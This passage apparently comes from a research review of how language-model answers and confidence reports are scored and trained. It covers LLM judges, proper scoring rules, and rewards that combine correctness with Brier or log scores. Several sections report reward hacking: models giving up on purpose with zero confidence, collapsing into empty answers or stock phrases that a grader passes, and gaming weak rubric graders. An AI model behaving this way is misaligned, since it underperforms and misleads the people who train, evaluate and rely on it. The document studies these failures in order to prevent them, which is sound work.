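| Judge: Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.32 to 0.57 | 5 | 20 |
| Judge: GPT-4o-mini | 0.21 to 0.53 | 10 | 26 |
| Mutual information from token probabilities (GEM) | 0.11 to 0.48 | 5 | 7 |
| Mutual information, whole texts | 0.04 to 0.29 | 15 | 0 |
| Mutual information, separate statements | 0.20 to 0.47 | 3 | 0 |

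The judges agreed most closely with people but were much easier to manipulate. The last column needs some caution, because a metric that gave every text the same score would never fail a rewording test. The whole-text metric partly has this problem, since it often failed to detect missing or corrupted information. The statement metric did well in both kinds of test.

Xu and colleagues tested hedging on five datasets, and it significantly raised the average score in all 20 combinations of judge and dataset. On one set of long answers to questions, the gain ranged from 0.30 to 0.79 standard deviations.

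The judges may not have preferred hedging itself, since exaggerating every claim also raised scores in 19 of the same 20 combinations, and rephrasing raised them in 17. Much of the gain probably came from having a language model rewrite the text, whatever the instructions. On that set of long answers, hedging raised all four judges' scores more than exaggeration did, but only by about 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations.

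The type of manipulation mostly explains the apparent conflict with Ramprasad and Wallace's finding that GPT-4o-mini was robust. In Xu and colleagues' tests, meaningless filler also did not significantly raise GPT-4o-mini's ratings of summaries, but fluent rewriting did.

Evaluators can run similar checks before they release a benchmark. Kruthof (2026) did this for *EditPropBench*, which tests whether models that edit a scientific manuscript update every sentence affected by a changed fact. Kruthof wrote simple programs to game the benchmark, including some that added hedges without making the required changes, and confirmed that hedging earned no undeserved credit. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that fixed checks like these can still miss tricks that a model would discover through training.

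### Why rewriting cannot add information about the reference

Rewriting an answer can't increase its mutual information with the reference if the rewriter hasn't seen the reference or learned anything else about the question. This follows from a theorem called the data-processing inequality. All the information the rewritten answer contains about the reference came from the original answer.

For example, suppose half of a class's proofs are correct according to the instructor, and a student's reviews agree with the instructor 90% of the time, whichever verdict is right. Each kind of agreement then makes up 45% of cases and each kind of disagreement 5%. If the reviews had nothing to do with the instructor's verdicts, each combination would make up 25%. One version of mutual information, called total variation, adds up these four gaps of 0.20 and halves the sum, which gives 0.4. Here is how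 different rewrites affect it:

| Rewrite | Mutual information |
| --- | --- |
| None | 0.4 |
| Change "correct" to "brilliant" and "incorrect" to "hopeless" | 0.4 |
| Change a random half of the verdicts to "hard to say" | 0.2 |
| Change every verdict to "may have some merit" | 0 |
| Swap "correct" and "incorrect" | 0.4 |

The last row shows that mutual information alone does not reward truth. A reviewer who is reliably wrong, like Savage's perfect fool, is as informative as one who is reliably right. Practical metrics can catch this by using a model to check whether the review supports the reference.

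Xu and colleagues' statement metric splits the reference into separate statements and uses a model to judge which of them the answer supports. It then does the same with references for other questions and subtracts that share of supported statements from the first. An answer that supports 7 of 10 statements in its own reference and 1 of 10 in an unrelated one scores 0.6. If generic praise makes it support one more statement in each, the shares rise to 0.8 and 0.2, and the score is still 0.6.

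The metric measures how much of the reference an answer covers, so an extra false claim doesn't lower the score if the model still finds support for the same statements. This is the reverse of factual precision, which penalizes false claims but not omissions.

The theorem also applies only to exact mutual information, which nobody can compute for real texts. If the estimate is never off by more than ε, even for manipulated texts, rewriting can raise the expected score by at most 2ε. But ε may have to be large to cover unusual wording.

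GEM measures how much an answer raises the probability that a language model assigns to the reference, and it failed seven rewording tests. On one set of peer reviews, even hedging raised its scores. The other two mutual-information metrics failed no tests, although they used Claude Haiku 4.5, which failed 20 tests as a direct judge. Their robustness therefore seems to come from how they use the model.

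### When hedging deserves credit

A score that penalized all hedging would encourage models to state uncertain claims as facts. If a model is 60% sure that the answer is 1912, "probably 1912" is better than "1912" because the user then knows to check it before relying on it. Xu and colleagues could treat hedging as a manipulation because their rewrites hedged every claim, regardless of how likely it was to be true.

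Hedging only the doubtful claims is different. Suppose a model makes ten claims, five with a 0.95 probability of being true and five with a 0.55 probability. A reader converts its wording into probabilities, and an evaluator applies the Brier score:

| Wording | How the reader interprets it | Expected Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No hedges | 1 for every claim | 0.25 |
| The same hedge on every claim | 0.75 for every claim | 0.19 |
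| Hedges only on the doubtful claims | 0.95 or 0.55 | 0.15 |

Hedging every claim corrects the overconfidence, but the reader still can't tell the two kinds of claim apart. Selective hedging shows the reader which is which and improves the Brier score.

### Turning words into probabilities

Linguistic calibration aims to have models use wording from which readers can form reliable probabilities. If a fixed reader interprets a text as giving an event probability r, and the model assigns it probability p, the expected Brier score is (r − p)² + p(1 − p), as before. The best text is the one that brings r closest to p, so the method is proper as far as the available words allow. If the reader takes "almost certainly" as 0.95 and "probably" as 0.7, a model that assigns the event 0.8 should use "probably".

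This depends on how the evaluator's reader interprets hedges. If the reader takes "probably" to mean 0.9, a model that gives a claim a probability of 0.9 learns to say "probably", which may mislead users who take it to mean 0.7. The evaluator must also use a proper score and choose the questions that the reader answers from the text. Otherwise, the model could score well by giving every claim the same moderate hedge or by avoiding uncertain subjects.

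Textual scoring rules apply similar ideas to whole reviews. *Aligned Textual Scoring Rules* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a method by Wu and Hartline in which a language model extracts a list of points from instructors' reviews of student homework. For each point, the model classifies whether a student's review supports it, contradicts it or does not mention it. The method treats an omission as a report of the overall frequency and scores the result with a proper scoring rule.

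Wu and Hartline proved that this is proper if the language model misreads a review less than half the time. They also proved that a reviewer with no information can't do better on average than by saying "I don't know", no matter how often the model misreads the text.

One of the rules they tested gives these scores for a point that is true of 20% of submissions:

| The review | Score if the point is true | Score if it is false | Average for a reviewer who knows only the 20% rate |
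| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agrees | 1 | 0.375 | 0.5 |
| Disagrees | 0 | 0.625 | 0.5 |
| Does not say | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A reviewer who knows the truth averages 0.7, so the rule rewards knowledge. But an ignorant reviewer averages 0.5 whether it guesses or stays silent. The rule is therefore proper but not strictly proper, because it removes the benefit of bluffing but doesn't penalize it.

The three categories also don't allow for partial confidence. A reviewer that thinks a point has a 25% chance of being true would average 0.53 by agreeing and 0.5 by staying silent, so it would score higher by asserting a point it thinks is probably false. Lu and colleagues assume that reviewers either know the answer or know only the overall rate, which fits the reviews in their data. That assumption would be poor for a model with many degrees of confidence, although the general approach could accept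 "likely correct" as a report of 0.7.

They searched among proper rules for the one that best matched the instructors' ratings of the reviews. Its scores had a correlation of 0.72 with those ratings, compared with 0.29 for the better of two earlier rules. A proper score can therefore agree fairly well with human ratings.

The Distributional Correctness Score takes a different approach, using a model's probabilities for the possible answers and for "I don't know". Burns (2025), in *Measuring Language Model Hallucinations Through Distributional Correctness*, defines it in its basic form as

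(probability of the correct answer − total probability of wrong answers) × (1 − probability of "I don't know").

Two models each give the correct answer a probability of 0.4. The first puts almost all the rest on wrong answers and scores −0.19. The second puts 0.39 on "I don't know" and scores +0.12. Both have the same accuracy, but Burns argues that the second is safer.

This score is not proper. Suppose a model's most likely answer has probability q of being correct. If the model puts a share d on "I don't know" and the rest on that answer, its expected score is (1 − d)²(2q − 1), and spreading probability over other answers only lowers it. If q is above 0.5, the model should claim complete certainty in its most likely answer, and if q is below 0.5, it should put everything on "I don't know". For example, a model that believes three answers have probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 scores 0.08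 on average if it reports those beliefs honestly and 0.4 if it claims certainty in the first answer. A model that optimized the score would never hedge partially, although the score was introduced to distinguish between kinds of hedging.

Burns says that the score is intentionally improper and is meant to reward trustworthy behaviour. Burns also considers it meaningless to ask how often each option is correct, since benchmark questions have fixed answers. But a model can be uncertain about a fixed fact, and an evaluator can check the model's probabilities across many questions. The Brier score requires only a probability and a recorded outcome, so it works for fixed facts as well as future events.

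The choice affects how to interpret Burns's results. All six models had negative scores on half of the 12 benchmarks, including TruthfulQA, which Burns takes as a sign that they tend to hallucinate. The highest score was 0.19, for Llama 3.1 8B on the general-knowledge benchmark MMLU, where its accuracy was 67.8%. If that model had put all its probability on its top answer to every question, it would have scored at least 0.36 without knowing anything more.

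## Scoring an answer together with its confidence

When a language model's confidence is scored on whether its own answer is correct, the model influences the event being scored by choosing the answer. Under a proper score alone, it does best by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and reporting a confidence of 0. A reward for correctness can remove this incentive if it is large enough relative to the score for confidence.

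### Deliberate wrong answers

Suppose a model is 90% sure that the capital of Australia is Canberra. If it answers "Canberra" with a confidence of 0.9, its expected Brier penalty is 0.09. If it answers "banana" with a confidence of 0, its penalty is 0. Both confidences are honest, so the example is consistent with strict propriety, which covers the choice of confidence but not the choice of answer.

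Let p be the probability that the model's answer is correct, and assume that the model reports p honestly. A reward equal to minus the Brier penalty then averages −p(1 − p), which is 0 when p is 0 or 1 and negative in between. Although a model can rarely guarantee a correct answer, it can always get the maximum reward of 0 by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and reporting zero confidence in it.

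Adding 1 point for a correct answer changes the average to p − p(1 − p) = p², which rises with p. But if the Brier penalty counts double, the average is p − 2p(1 − p) = 2p² − p, which is negative for any p between 0 and 0.5. If the logarithmic score replaces the Brier penalty, the average is p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p), which is negative for any p between 0 and about 0.648.

| Probability of being correct | Brier alone | Correctness plus Brier | Correctness plus twice Brier | Correctness plus log score |
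| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | −0.16 | 0.04 | −0.12 | −0.30 |
| 0.4 | −0.24 | 0.16 | −0.08 | −0.27 |
| 0.6 | −0.24 | 0.36 | 0.12 | −0.07 |
| 0.8 | −0.16 | 0.64 | 0.48 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Of these four rewards, only correctness plus Brier always gives a higher expected reward to an answer that is more likely to be right. With the doubled penalty, a model with a 40% chance of being right has an expected reward of −0.08 if it answers and 0 if it gives up. The doubled penalty can also favour the worse of two genuine attempts. An answer with a 20% chance of being right gets −0.12 on average, while one with a 10% chance gets −0.08.

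Lu and colleagues' correction for calibration errors on a model's top answer works for the same reason, because minimizing 1 − p² is the same as maximizing p².

Correctness plus Brier rewards improvement unevenly. Raising p from 0.1 to 0.2 adds 0.03 to the expected reward and raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 adds 0.17, while a reward for correctness alone adds 0.1 in both cases. A model trained on the combination therefore gains less from getting slightly better at hard questions than at easy ones.

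### Conditions for effort and honesty

Tan and colleagues consider any reward that pays f(c) for a correct answer with confidence c and g(c) for a wrong one. They call it non-hackable if it meets three conditions:

1. f(c) rises with c, and g(c) falls.
2. For every p, the expected reward p × f(c) + (1 − p) × g(c) is highest when c = p.
3. The best expected reward, p × f(p) + (1 − p) × g(p), rises with p.

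The second condition is propriety, and the third gives the model an incentive to provide its best answer. The weak version of the definition allows ties, so a plain reward for correctness satisfies it even though that reward gives the model no incentive to report its confidence honestly.

The third condition reduces to a simple test. The slope of the best expected reward is

f(p) − g(p) + [p × f′(p) + (1 − p) × g′(p)],

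and the part in brackets is 0, because an honest confidence is already the best one. So a better answer pays more as long as being right earns more than being wrong at the same confidence. Since f rises and g falls, the gap between them is smallest at a confidence of 0. It is therefore enough to check that a correct answer with confidence 0 earns at least as much as a wrong one.

The Brier penalty alone fails the test, because at confidence 0 a correct answer scores −1 and a wrong one scores 0. Adding 1 point for correctness makes both score 0, so the reward just passes. Doubling the Brier penalty then returns the correct answer to −1, so the reward fails. The logarithmic score gives a correct answer with confidence 0 an infinite penalty, which no fixed reward for correctness can offset.

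In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) had already proved a version of this result for a fixed correctness reward. They showed that any bounded proper score can be combined safely with a large enough reward for correctness. Tan and colleagues extend the result to correctness rewards that vary with confidence.

Sometimes a developer wants a model to give up on questions it will probably get wrong. Tan and colleagues suggest taking a non-hackable reward, choosing a cutoff q, and subtracting f(q) from the reward for correct answers and g(q) from the reward for wrong ones. For correctness plus Brier, the best expected reward becomes (p − q)², which falls until p reaches q and then rises. But a deliberately wrong answer with confidence 0 now receives q², so a genuine attempt has a higher expected reward only if p is above 2q. A developer who wants the model to give up below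 0.5 should therefore set q to 0.25. The resulting reward is the same as correctness plus twice Brier, apart from scale and a constant.

### Averaging over thresholds

The same reward follows from the threshold penalty, which gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. Suppose the model states a confidence c, and the evaluator applies the penalty at every threshold t from 0 to 1, treating the model as having answered wherever c exceeds t and as having abstained elsewhere. If the evaluator weights each threshold by 2(1 − t), the total for a correct answer is

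∫₀ᶜ 2(1 − t) dt = 2c − c² = 1 − (1 − c)²,

and the total for a wrong answer is

−∫₀ᶜ 2(1 − t) × t/(1 − t) dt = −∫₀ᶜ 2t dt = −c².

This score is correctness (1 if the answer is right, 0 if it is wrong) minus the Brier penalty, which is the squared difference between the stated confidence and correctness. An answer given with a confidence of 0.7 scores 0.91 if it is right and −0.49 if it is wrong.

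The weight 2(1 − t) is larger at low thresholds to offset the larger numbers that the penalty version of the score uses at high ones. In the version that gives credit for abstaining, the same average weights all thresholds equally. This agrees with the earlier result that the Brier score gives equal weight to every cutoff a user might have.

As Moon notes, the general idea goes back to Schervish's 1989 theorem, mentioned earlier. Tan and colleagues prove that every reward that is non-hackable in the weak sense is a weighted average of threshold penalties, plus constants that favour correct answers or are neutral. They took the approach from two recent papers that design rewards this way, by Jiayun Wu and colleagues and by Sean Wu and colleagues. Weighting the penalties equally produces a reward from Sean Wu and colleagues' paper, which gives c for a correct answer and c + ln(1 − c) for a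 wrong one. Tan and colleagues call it the Brier-log hybrid because it resembles half the correctness-plus-Brier reward at low confidence and the logarithmic score at high confidence.

### Training on hackable rewards

To see whether models exploit these rewards, Tan and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters on each of them. Two of their datasets, BigMath and DeepMath, contain mathematics problems. A third, HotpotQA-Modified, contains questions about a set of short texts, two of which are relevant. The easy questions come with both relevant texts, the medium ones with one and the hard ones with neither. These are the shares of correct answers after training:

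| Reward | HotpotQA-Modified, easy | HotpotQA-Modified, medium | HotpotQA-Modified, hard | DeepMath, hard | BigMath, hard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% | 41.9% | 32.3% |
| Brier or log score alone | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Correctness plus log score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% | 0.0% | 27.5% |
| Correctness plus twice Brier | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% | 0.0% | 31.9% |
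| Correctness plus Brier | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% | 39.8% | 31.2% |
| Brier-log hybrid | 61.1% | 40.0% | 19.2% | 29.2% | 31.7% |

When trained on a proper score alone, the model almost entirely stopped giving correct answers. On BigMath, the version trained on the Brier score had an accuracy of 0.01%, an ECE of 0.005 and a Brier score of 0.0002. A model that is almost always wrong and reports almost no confidence can therefore score well on both ECE and the Brier score, but its accuracy reveals the problem.

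On HotpotQA-Modified, the hackable combinations reduced accuracy more on hard questions than on easy ones. With the doubled Brier penalty, the model gave 16% fewer correct answers to easy questions and 54% fewer to hard ones than when trained on correctness only. This roughly matches the theory, since giving up increases the expected reward only when the chance of success is low. Tan and colleagues warn that a developer could miss such a loss if overall accuracy still rose during training. In some replies the model openly gave up, for example by answering "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

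The damage varied widely between datasets. On BigMath, the doubled penalty did almost no harm, with overall accuracy at 67.1%, compared with 67.4% for correctness only, and accuracy on the hard questions barely changed. On DeepMath, accuracy fell almost to zero with both hackable combinations. One possible reason is that on DeepMath and HotpotQA-Modified, the model trained only on correctness answered fewer than half the questions correctly overall. At that accuracy, answering everything would lose points on average, and Che and colleagues expect training with an abstention option to collapse under the same condition. But this can't be the full explanation, because the model began BigMath training at only 25% accuracy.

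Damani and colleagues also got mixed results with correctness plus log score. In a toy task, their model saw up to five random draws from five options and had to predict the next one, but it could instead reply "−1" with a confidence of 0. It learned to reply "−1" nearly every time, which gave it an accuracy of 0% and an ECE of 0.00. With correctness plus Brier, it reached an accuracy of 34.4% and an ECE of 0.02. But when they trained a 7-billion-parameter model on their own version of HotpotQA-Modified with the log score, accuracy did not collapse. It was 59.5% on questions with both relevant texts, close to the 62.1% for correctness plus Brier. Tan and colleagues' smaller model got only 20.2% of such questions right after training on the log score. Damani and colleagues suspect that both the data and the model's size matter.

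A developer can make the log score safe by giving it a small weight and ruling out extreme confidences. Tan and colleagues set the lowest possible confidence to 1/202. With that limit and a log score weight of about 0.19, a model can never raise its score by giving up. Accuracy stayed close to that of the model trained only on correctness.

Accuracy also held up under most of the non-hackable rewards. The main exception was the Brier-log hybrid on DeepMath, where accuracy on easy questions fell from 53.1% to 33.1%, possibly because the hybrid gives so little reward for uncertain answers. An answer with a 40% chance of being right receives 0.09 on average, compared with 0.16 under correctness plus Brier and 0.40 under correctness only. A non-hackable reward makes the best answer optimal, but that answer can still be hard to find in training when the reward for improving is small.

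### What training on correctness plus Brier achieved

Damani and colleagues tested correctness plus Brier against several alternatives. In their main experiment, they trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 20,000 HotpotQA questions and tested it on HotpotQA and six other datasets. In the table, "ranking" is how often a random correct answer had higher confidence than a random wrong one, where chance is 0.5.

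| Training reward | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Ranking | Accuracy, other datasets | ECE, other datasets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (original model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness, with 0.5 for abstaining | 62.1% | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.61 | 54% | 0.35 |
| Brier, applied only to the confidence | 62.0% | 0.08 | 0.24 | 0.53 | 52.8% | 0.25 |
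| Correctness plus Brier | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

Training only on correctness made the model almost completely certain of every answer. Adding the Brier score removed most of that overconfidence and lowered accuracy by about one point.

The model could have achieved most of the improvement in its Brier score without knowing which answers were wrong. A model that was right 62.1% of the time and always reported 0.621 would get a Brier score of about 0.235, so knowledge of individual answers accounts for only about 0.025 of the drop from 0.37 to 0.21. The rise in the ranking score from 0.50 to 0.69 shows that the model did have some of this knowledge, and it used a wide range of confidences.

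The row with 0.5 for abstaining shows the limits of a single threshold, which gives the model no reason to distinguish a confidence of 0.6 from one of 0.95. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because Damani and colleagues then told this model never to abstain and asked it for confidences, which it had not been trained to give.

Another way to prevent deliberate wrong answers is to stop the reward for confidence from influencing the answer. For the fourth row, Damani and colleagues took the model trained only on correctness and applied the Brier reward just to the text in which it assessed its answer and stated a confidence. The model kept its accuracy, whereas applying the same reward to the whole response reduced accuracy to zero. But the model had learned little more than its overall accuracy, with a ranking score of 0.53 and a Brier score of 0.24. The researchers suggest that the model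 trained on correctness may have been a poor starting point.

A separate classifier can also supply the confidence, but this requires running a second model. When trained on mathematics, the correctness-plus-Brier model had an accuracy of 72.7% and an ECE of 0.10, compared with 72.9% and 0.26 for the correctness-only model. A classifier applied to the correctness-only model's answers also had an ECE of 0.10, and it ranked answers better than the correctness-plus-Brier model, with a score of 0.78 compared with 0.67. On unfamiliar datasets, the correctness-plus-Brier model ranked answers slightly better, with a score of 0.60 compared with 0.57 for the better of two classifiers.

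The model trained with correctness plus Brier was also prompted to write an analysis of its uncertainty, which could have explained the gains. But without that analysis, its ECE on HotpotQA rose only from 0.03 to 0.09. Prompting the correctness-only model for the same analysis lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34, so most of the improvement came from the reward.

The gains were smaller for some other models. Qwen3-8B had an ECE of 0.23 with correctness plus Brier and 0.36 with correctness only. Calibration was also worse on unfamiliar questions (last column). On some of those datasets, when the first model answered a question several times, its confidences in mutually exclusive answers often added up to more than 1. The reward scores one answer at a time, so it does not directly penalize this contradiction.

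A model's accuracy can drop for reasons other than learning to give up. In one variant, Damani and colleagues fine-tuned the model on written examples of uncertainty analysis before training it on mathematics. Its accuracy on other subjects was 43.8%, compared with 50.9% without the fine-tuning. They read its responses and found that it often worked out the right answer but then put an unrelated number in the answer field. When they added a one-sentence instruction against this to the prompt, accuracy rose to 49.8%.

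### Over- and underconfidence

The same report maximizes every non-hackable reward, but the rewards differ in how much they penalize other reports. The table shows the expected loss from stating a confidence of 0.9 or 0.5 when a model's answer has a 0.7 chance of being correct. The last two columns show results from Tan and colleagues' BigMath experiment.

| Reward | Loss from stating 0.9 | Loss from stating 0.5 | Average confidence minus accuracy | ECE |
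| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correctness only | 0 | 0 | +31.7 points | 0.317 |
| Overconfidence-1000 | 0.004 | 0.006 | +18.3 points | 0.183 |
| Correctness plus Brier | 0.040 | 0.040 | +2.4 points | 0.024 |
| Underconfidence-4 | 0.081 | 0.049 | −4.2 points | 0.044 |
| Brier-log hybrid | 0.130 | 0.047 | +0.5 points | 0.047 |

These rewards correspond to different weights on the thresholds. The correctness-only reward puts all its weight on t = 0, where guessing is always the right choice. Overconfidence-1000 puts most of its weight on low thresholds, while Underconfidence-4 and the hybrid emphasize high ones. A developer whose users lose a lot from confident mistakes might prefer one of the last two.

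If training worked perfectly, all of these rewards except correctness-only would lead to the same honest confidences. But the model began with an average confidence of about 95% and an accuracy of 25%, and Overconfidence-1000 penalizes overconfidence so weakly that much of it remained after 500 training steps. The other datasets and models showed a similar trend, except for Qwen3-4B on DeepMath, whose results Tan and colleagues attribute to many badly formatted responses.

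### How the training algorithm can spoil a proper reward

A reward can be strictly proper and still produce overconfident models if the training algorithm rescales it. GRPO subtracts the average reward in each group, then divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) showed that this division makes models overconfident when they forecast uncertain events.

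Suppose an event has a probability of 0.7, and a group contains two forecasts, 0.7 and 0.9. Under the logarithmic score, the honest forecast of 0.7 is better by 0.15 on average, because the forecast of 0.9 does slightly better if the event happens and much worse if it doesn't. But with two forecasts, dividing by the standard deviation always turns the better score into +1 and the worse score into −1. The forecast of 0.9 therefore gets +1 with probability 0.7 and −1 with probability 0.3, for an average of +0.4, so training reinforces the worse forecast. The Brier score would give the same result, because only the order of the two scores matters after the division.

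Subtracting the group's average is harmless because it moves both rewards by the same amount. Dividing by the standard deviation causes the problem because its value depends on the outcome. Skill scores are improper for a similar reason.

In larger groups, the bias is less extreme at first but reinforces itself. When most forecasts are above 0.5, the rewards are more spread out if the event doesn't happen than if it does. Dividing by the spread therefore shrinks the losses from overconfidence more than the gains. This makes the forecasts more extreme, which further increases the difference in spread.

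Bereket and Leskovec first tested this on 10,000 simulated yes-or-no questions in 20 categories, each with its own true probability. They rewarded a minimal model with the logarithmic score and let it choose any percentage from 1 to 99. With standard GRPO, the model learned to forecast 99% for every category with a probability above 0.5 and 1% for the others. Its ECE was 0.239, compared with 0.002 when they left out the division.

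They then trained Qwen3-4B to forecast whether suppressing a particular gene would strongly affect a cell, using results from real experiments:

| Training algorithm | ECE | Ranking | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GRPO | 0.292 | 0.69 | 67% |
| GRPO without the division | 0.036 | 0.72 | 68% |
| RLOO | 0.040 | 0.72 | 68% |
| PPO | 0.038 | 0.72 | 67% |

RLOO and PPO, two other common algorithms, do not divide by the group's standard deviation. Accuracy here means being on the correct side of 0.5, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would not have noticed the overconfidence.

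The comparison probably overstates the harm in practice. For the other three methods, Bereket and Leskovec chose the checkpoint with the best score on validation data. For standard GRPO, they used an equally late checkpoint to see where training would lead, even though its validation score had started falling much earlier. A developer who selected checkpoints by a proper score would have stopped sooner and probably got a less overconfident model.

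Damani et al. and Tan et al. both left out the division, so their experiments don't show how correctness plus Brier would perform under standard GRPO. The bias could be different there, because a group can contain both correct and wrong answers, whereas all the forecasts in each of Bereket and Leskovec's groups were scored against the same outcome.

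## When the recorded outcome is not the truth

All the rewards in the previous section depend on whether a grader marks an answer correct or incorrect. A proper score therefore rewards a model for reporting the probability that the grader will mark its answer correct. If the grader makes mistakes, this differs from the probability that the answer is true.

Suppose a grader fails a fraction a of right answers and passes a fraction b of wrong ones. An answer that is right with probability p then passes with probability

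p(1 − a) + (1 − p)b,

and every strictly proper rule makes this the best report. With p = 0.6, a = 0 and b = 0.1, it is 0.64. A model that reports 0.6 anyway loses 0.04² = 0.0016 on the expected Brier score.

### How often graders err

In *Why Don't You Know?* (2026), a language model's marks on answers to three kinds of factual question matched a human's on 98% to 100% of a sample. Other graders are stricter than humans. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a language model grading GPT-4o's answers to legal questions failed 15% of the answers that humans accepted, often because they were accurate but underspecified, and passed about 3% of those that humans rejected.

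Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, review 58 studies of grader error in reinforcement learning. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, a program that compared answers by fixed rules failed 10.4% of right answers and passed no wrong ones, while a language model failed 16.2% of right answers and passed 33.6% of wrong ones. A reward model called AceMath-7B-RM had the opposite bias, failing 39.2% of right answers and passing only 2.0% of wrong ones. These are the best reports under each grader:

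| Grader | a | b | Best report if p = 0.2 | Best report if p = 0.6 | Best report if p = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Perfect | 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 1 |
| Rules, mathematics | 0.104 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.54 | 0.90 |
| Language model, law | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.19 | 0.52 | 0.85 |
| Language model, mathematics | 0.162 | 0.336 | 0.44 | 0.64 | 0.84 |
| Reward model, mathematics | 0.392 | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.37 | 0.61 |

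An evaluator who knows a and b can undo the distortion by converting a report of r to a belief of (r − b)/(1 − a − b). The evaluator can instead correct the score itself, by counting a pass as (1 − b)/(1 − a − b) rather than 1 and a fail as −b/(1 − a − b) rather than 0. These values have an expected value of p, so the best report under the Brier score is p again. With a = 0 and b = 0.1, a pass counts as 1 and a fail as about −0.11.

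The correction works only if the error rates are the same for every answer, and they usually aren't. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) found that three rule-based graders marked 14% of correct answers to mathematics problems wrong on average, because the rules did not recognize equivalent forms such as "3 hours" and "180 minutes". On general science questions, the graders could reject more than 40% of correct answers. They also rejected a larger share of correct answers from stronger models, so a strong model that reported its confidence honestly could look more overconfident than a weak one.

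Grader error can change which confidence method looks best. For example, if a grader wrongly fails long answers, a method that assigns low confidence to long answers gets credit for predicting the grader's mistakes. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) examines this problem for short answers.

### Answers chosen to pass

The problem is worse when the model also chooses the answer. Suppose answer A is true with probability 0.6 and passes the grader with probability 0.6, while answer B is true with probability 0.2 and passes with probability 0.7. Under correctness plus Brier, the highest expected reward for each answer is the square of its passing probability, which is 0.36 for A and 0.49 for B. The model therefore gives B with a confidence of 0.7. Over many such questions, 70% of its answers pass, so the model is perfectly calibrated to the grader, but only 20% of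 the answers are true.

Another non-hackable reward would not fix this, because all such rewards favour the answer most likely to pass. Tan and colleagues assume that each question has a well-defined set of correct answers and that the reward checks whether an answer is in that set.

The example depends on the model finding a kind of answer that the grader treats too leniently. For B to pass 70% of the time, the grader has to accept at least 62.5% of the wrong answers of that kind. If a and b are instead the same for every answer and add up to less than 1, the passing probability is b + (1 − a − b)p. This rises with p, so the answer most likely to be correct is still the best one to give.

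Training experiments mostly support this distinction. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) concludes that random errors mainly slow learning as long as 1 − a − b is positive. If it is zero or negative, more training can't help. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, researchers flipped the marks on 40% of the questions, which leaves 1 − a − b at 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% when the marks were correct. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% were flipped, so a positive value doesn't guarantee that training will succeed.

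Errors that a model can trigger do far more damage. In one arithmetic experiment, researchers made the grader pass wrong answers containing "python", and the model's accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. When a similar flaw worked only half the time, the model did not learn to use it. Models also find flaws that nobody planted. With one language-model grader, 94% of outputs became the phrase "Thought Process:". With another, five of ten training runs collapsed, mostly into empty answers.

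These runs rewarded only passing marks. If they had also rewarded confidence reports with a proper scoring rule, a model whose empty answers nearly always passed would have scored best by reporting a confidence near 1.

A grader's accuracy on a fixed set of answers is a poor guide to how well it will work in training. Huang and colleagues used a small language model to recheck answers that a rule-based grader had rejected. Fine-tuning this model raised the share of right answers it recovered from 49% to 62% and made the answers it accepted more likely to be right. But a model trained against the fine-tuned grader reached at most 55.6% on a set of mathematics benchmarks, compared with 57.3% with the original grader, because it learned to produce patterns that made the fine-tuned grader accept wrong answers.

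Similar problems arise when graders mark long answers against a rubric, a list of criteria such as "mentions the maximum dose". Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model on medical questions with GPT-4o-mini as the grader. At regular intervals, they had three stronger models check whether its answers met the criteria for which it had newly gained credit. The share of these criteria that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. When a stronger grader was used in training, the share stayed between 15% and 21%.

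The three stronger models can also be wrong, but the result held on a separate medical benchmark, HealthBench. The model trained with the weak grader peaked partway through training and then lost a quarter of its gain, while the one trained with the strong grader kept improving. The weak grader gave about seven times as many wrong credits as the strong one, but both made similar kinds of mistakes. A typical mistake was accepting an answer that met only half of a two-part criterion.

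Mahmoud and colleagues found that factual correctness declined while rubric scores rose, even with the strong grader. The rubrics mostly rewarded answers for including particular content, which encouraged longer answers with more claims. Even if the grader marked every criterion correctly, the total score would not measure whether the answer was true.

### Why the marks cannot reveal the errors

Suppose a grader passes every right answer and some wrong ones. During training, the pass rate rises from 50% to 70%, but the share of passed answers that are wrong rises from 10% to 50%. The reward has improved, but the share of all answers that are right has fallen from 45% to 35%.

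Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove that the training record can't reveal on its own whether the grader passed wrong answers, even if it includes every question, answer, mark and model parameter. If the grader gives the same marks in a world where every passed answer is right and a world where some are wrong, training proceeds in the same way and produces the same record in both. An alarm based on the record would go off equally often in both worlds, and an ECE or Brier score computed from those marks would also be the same.

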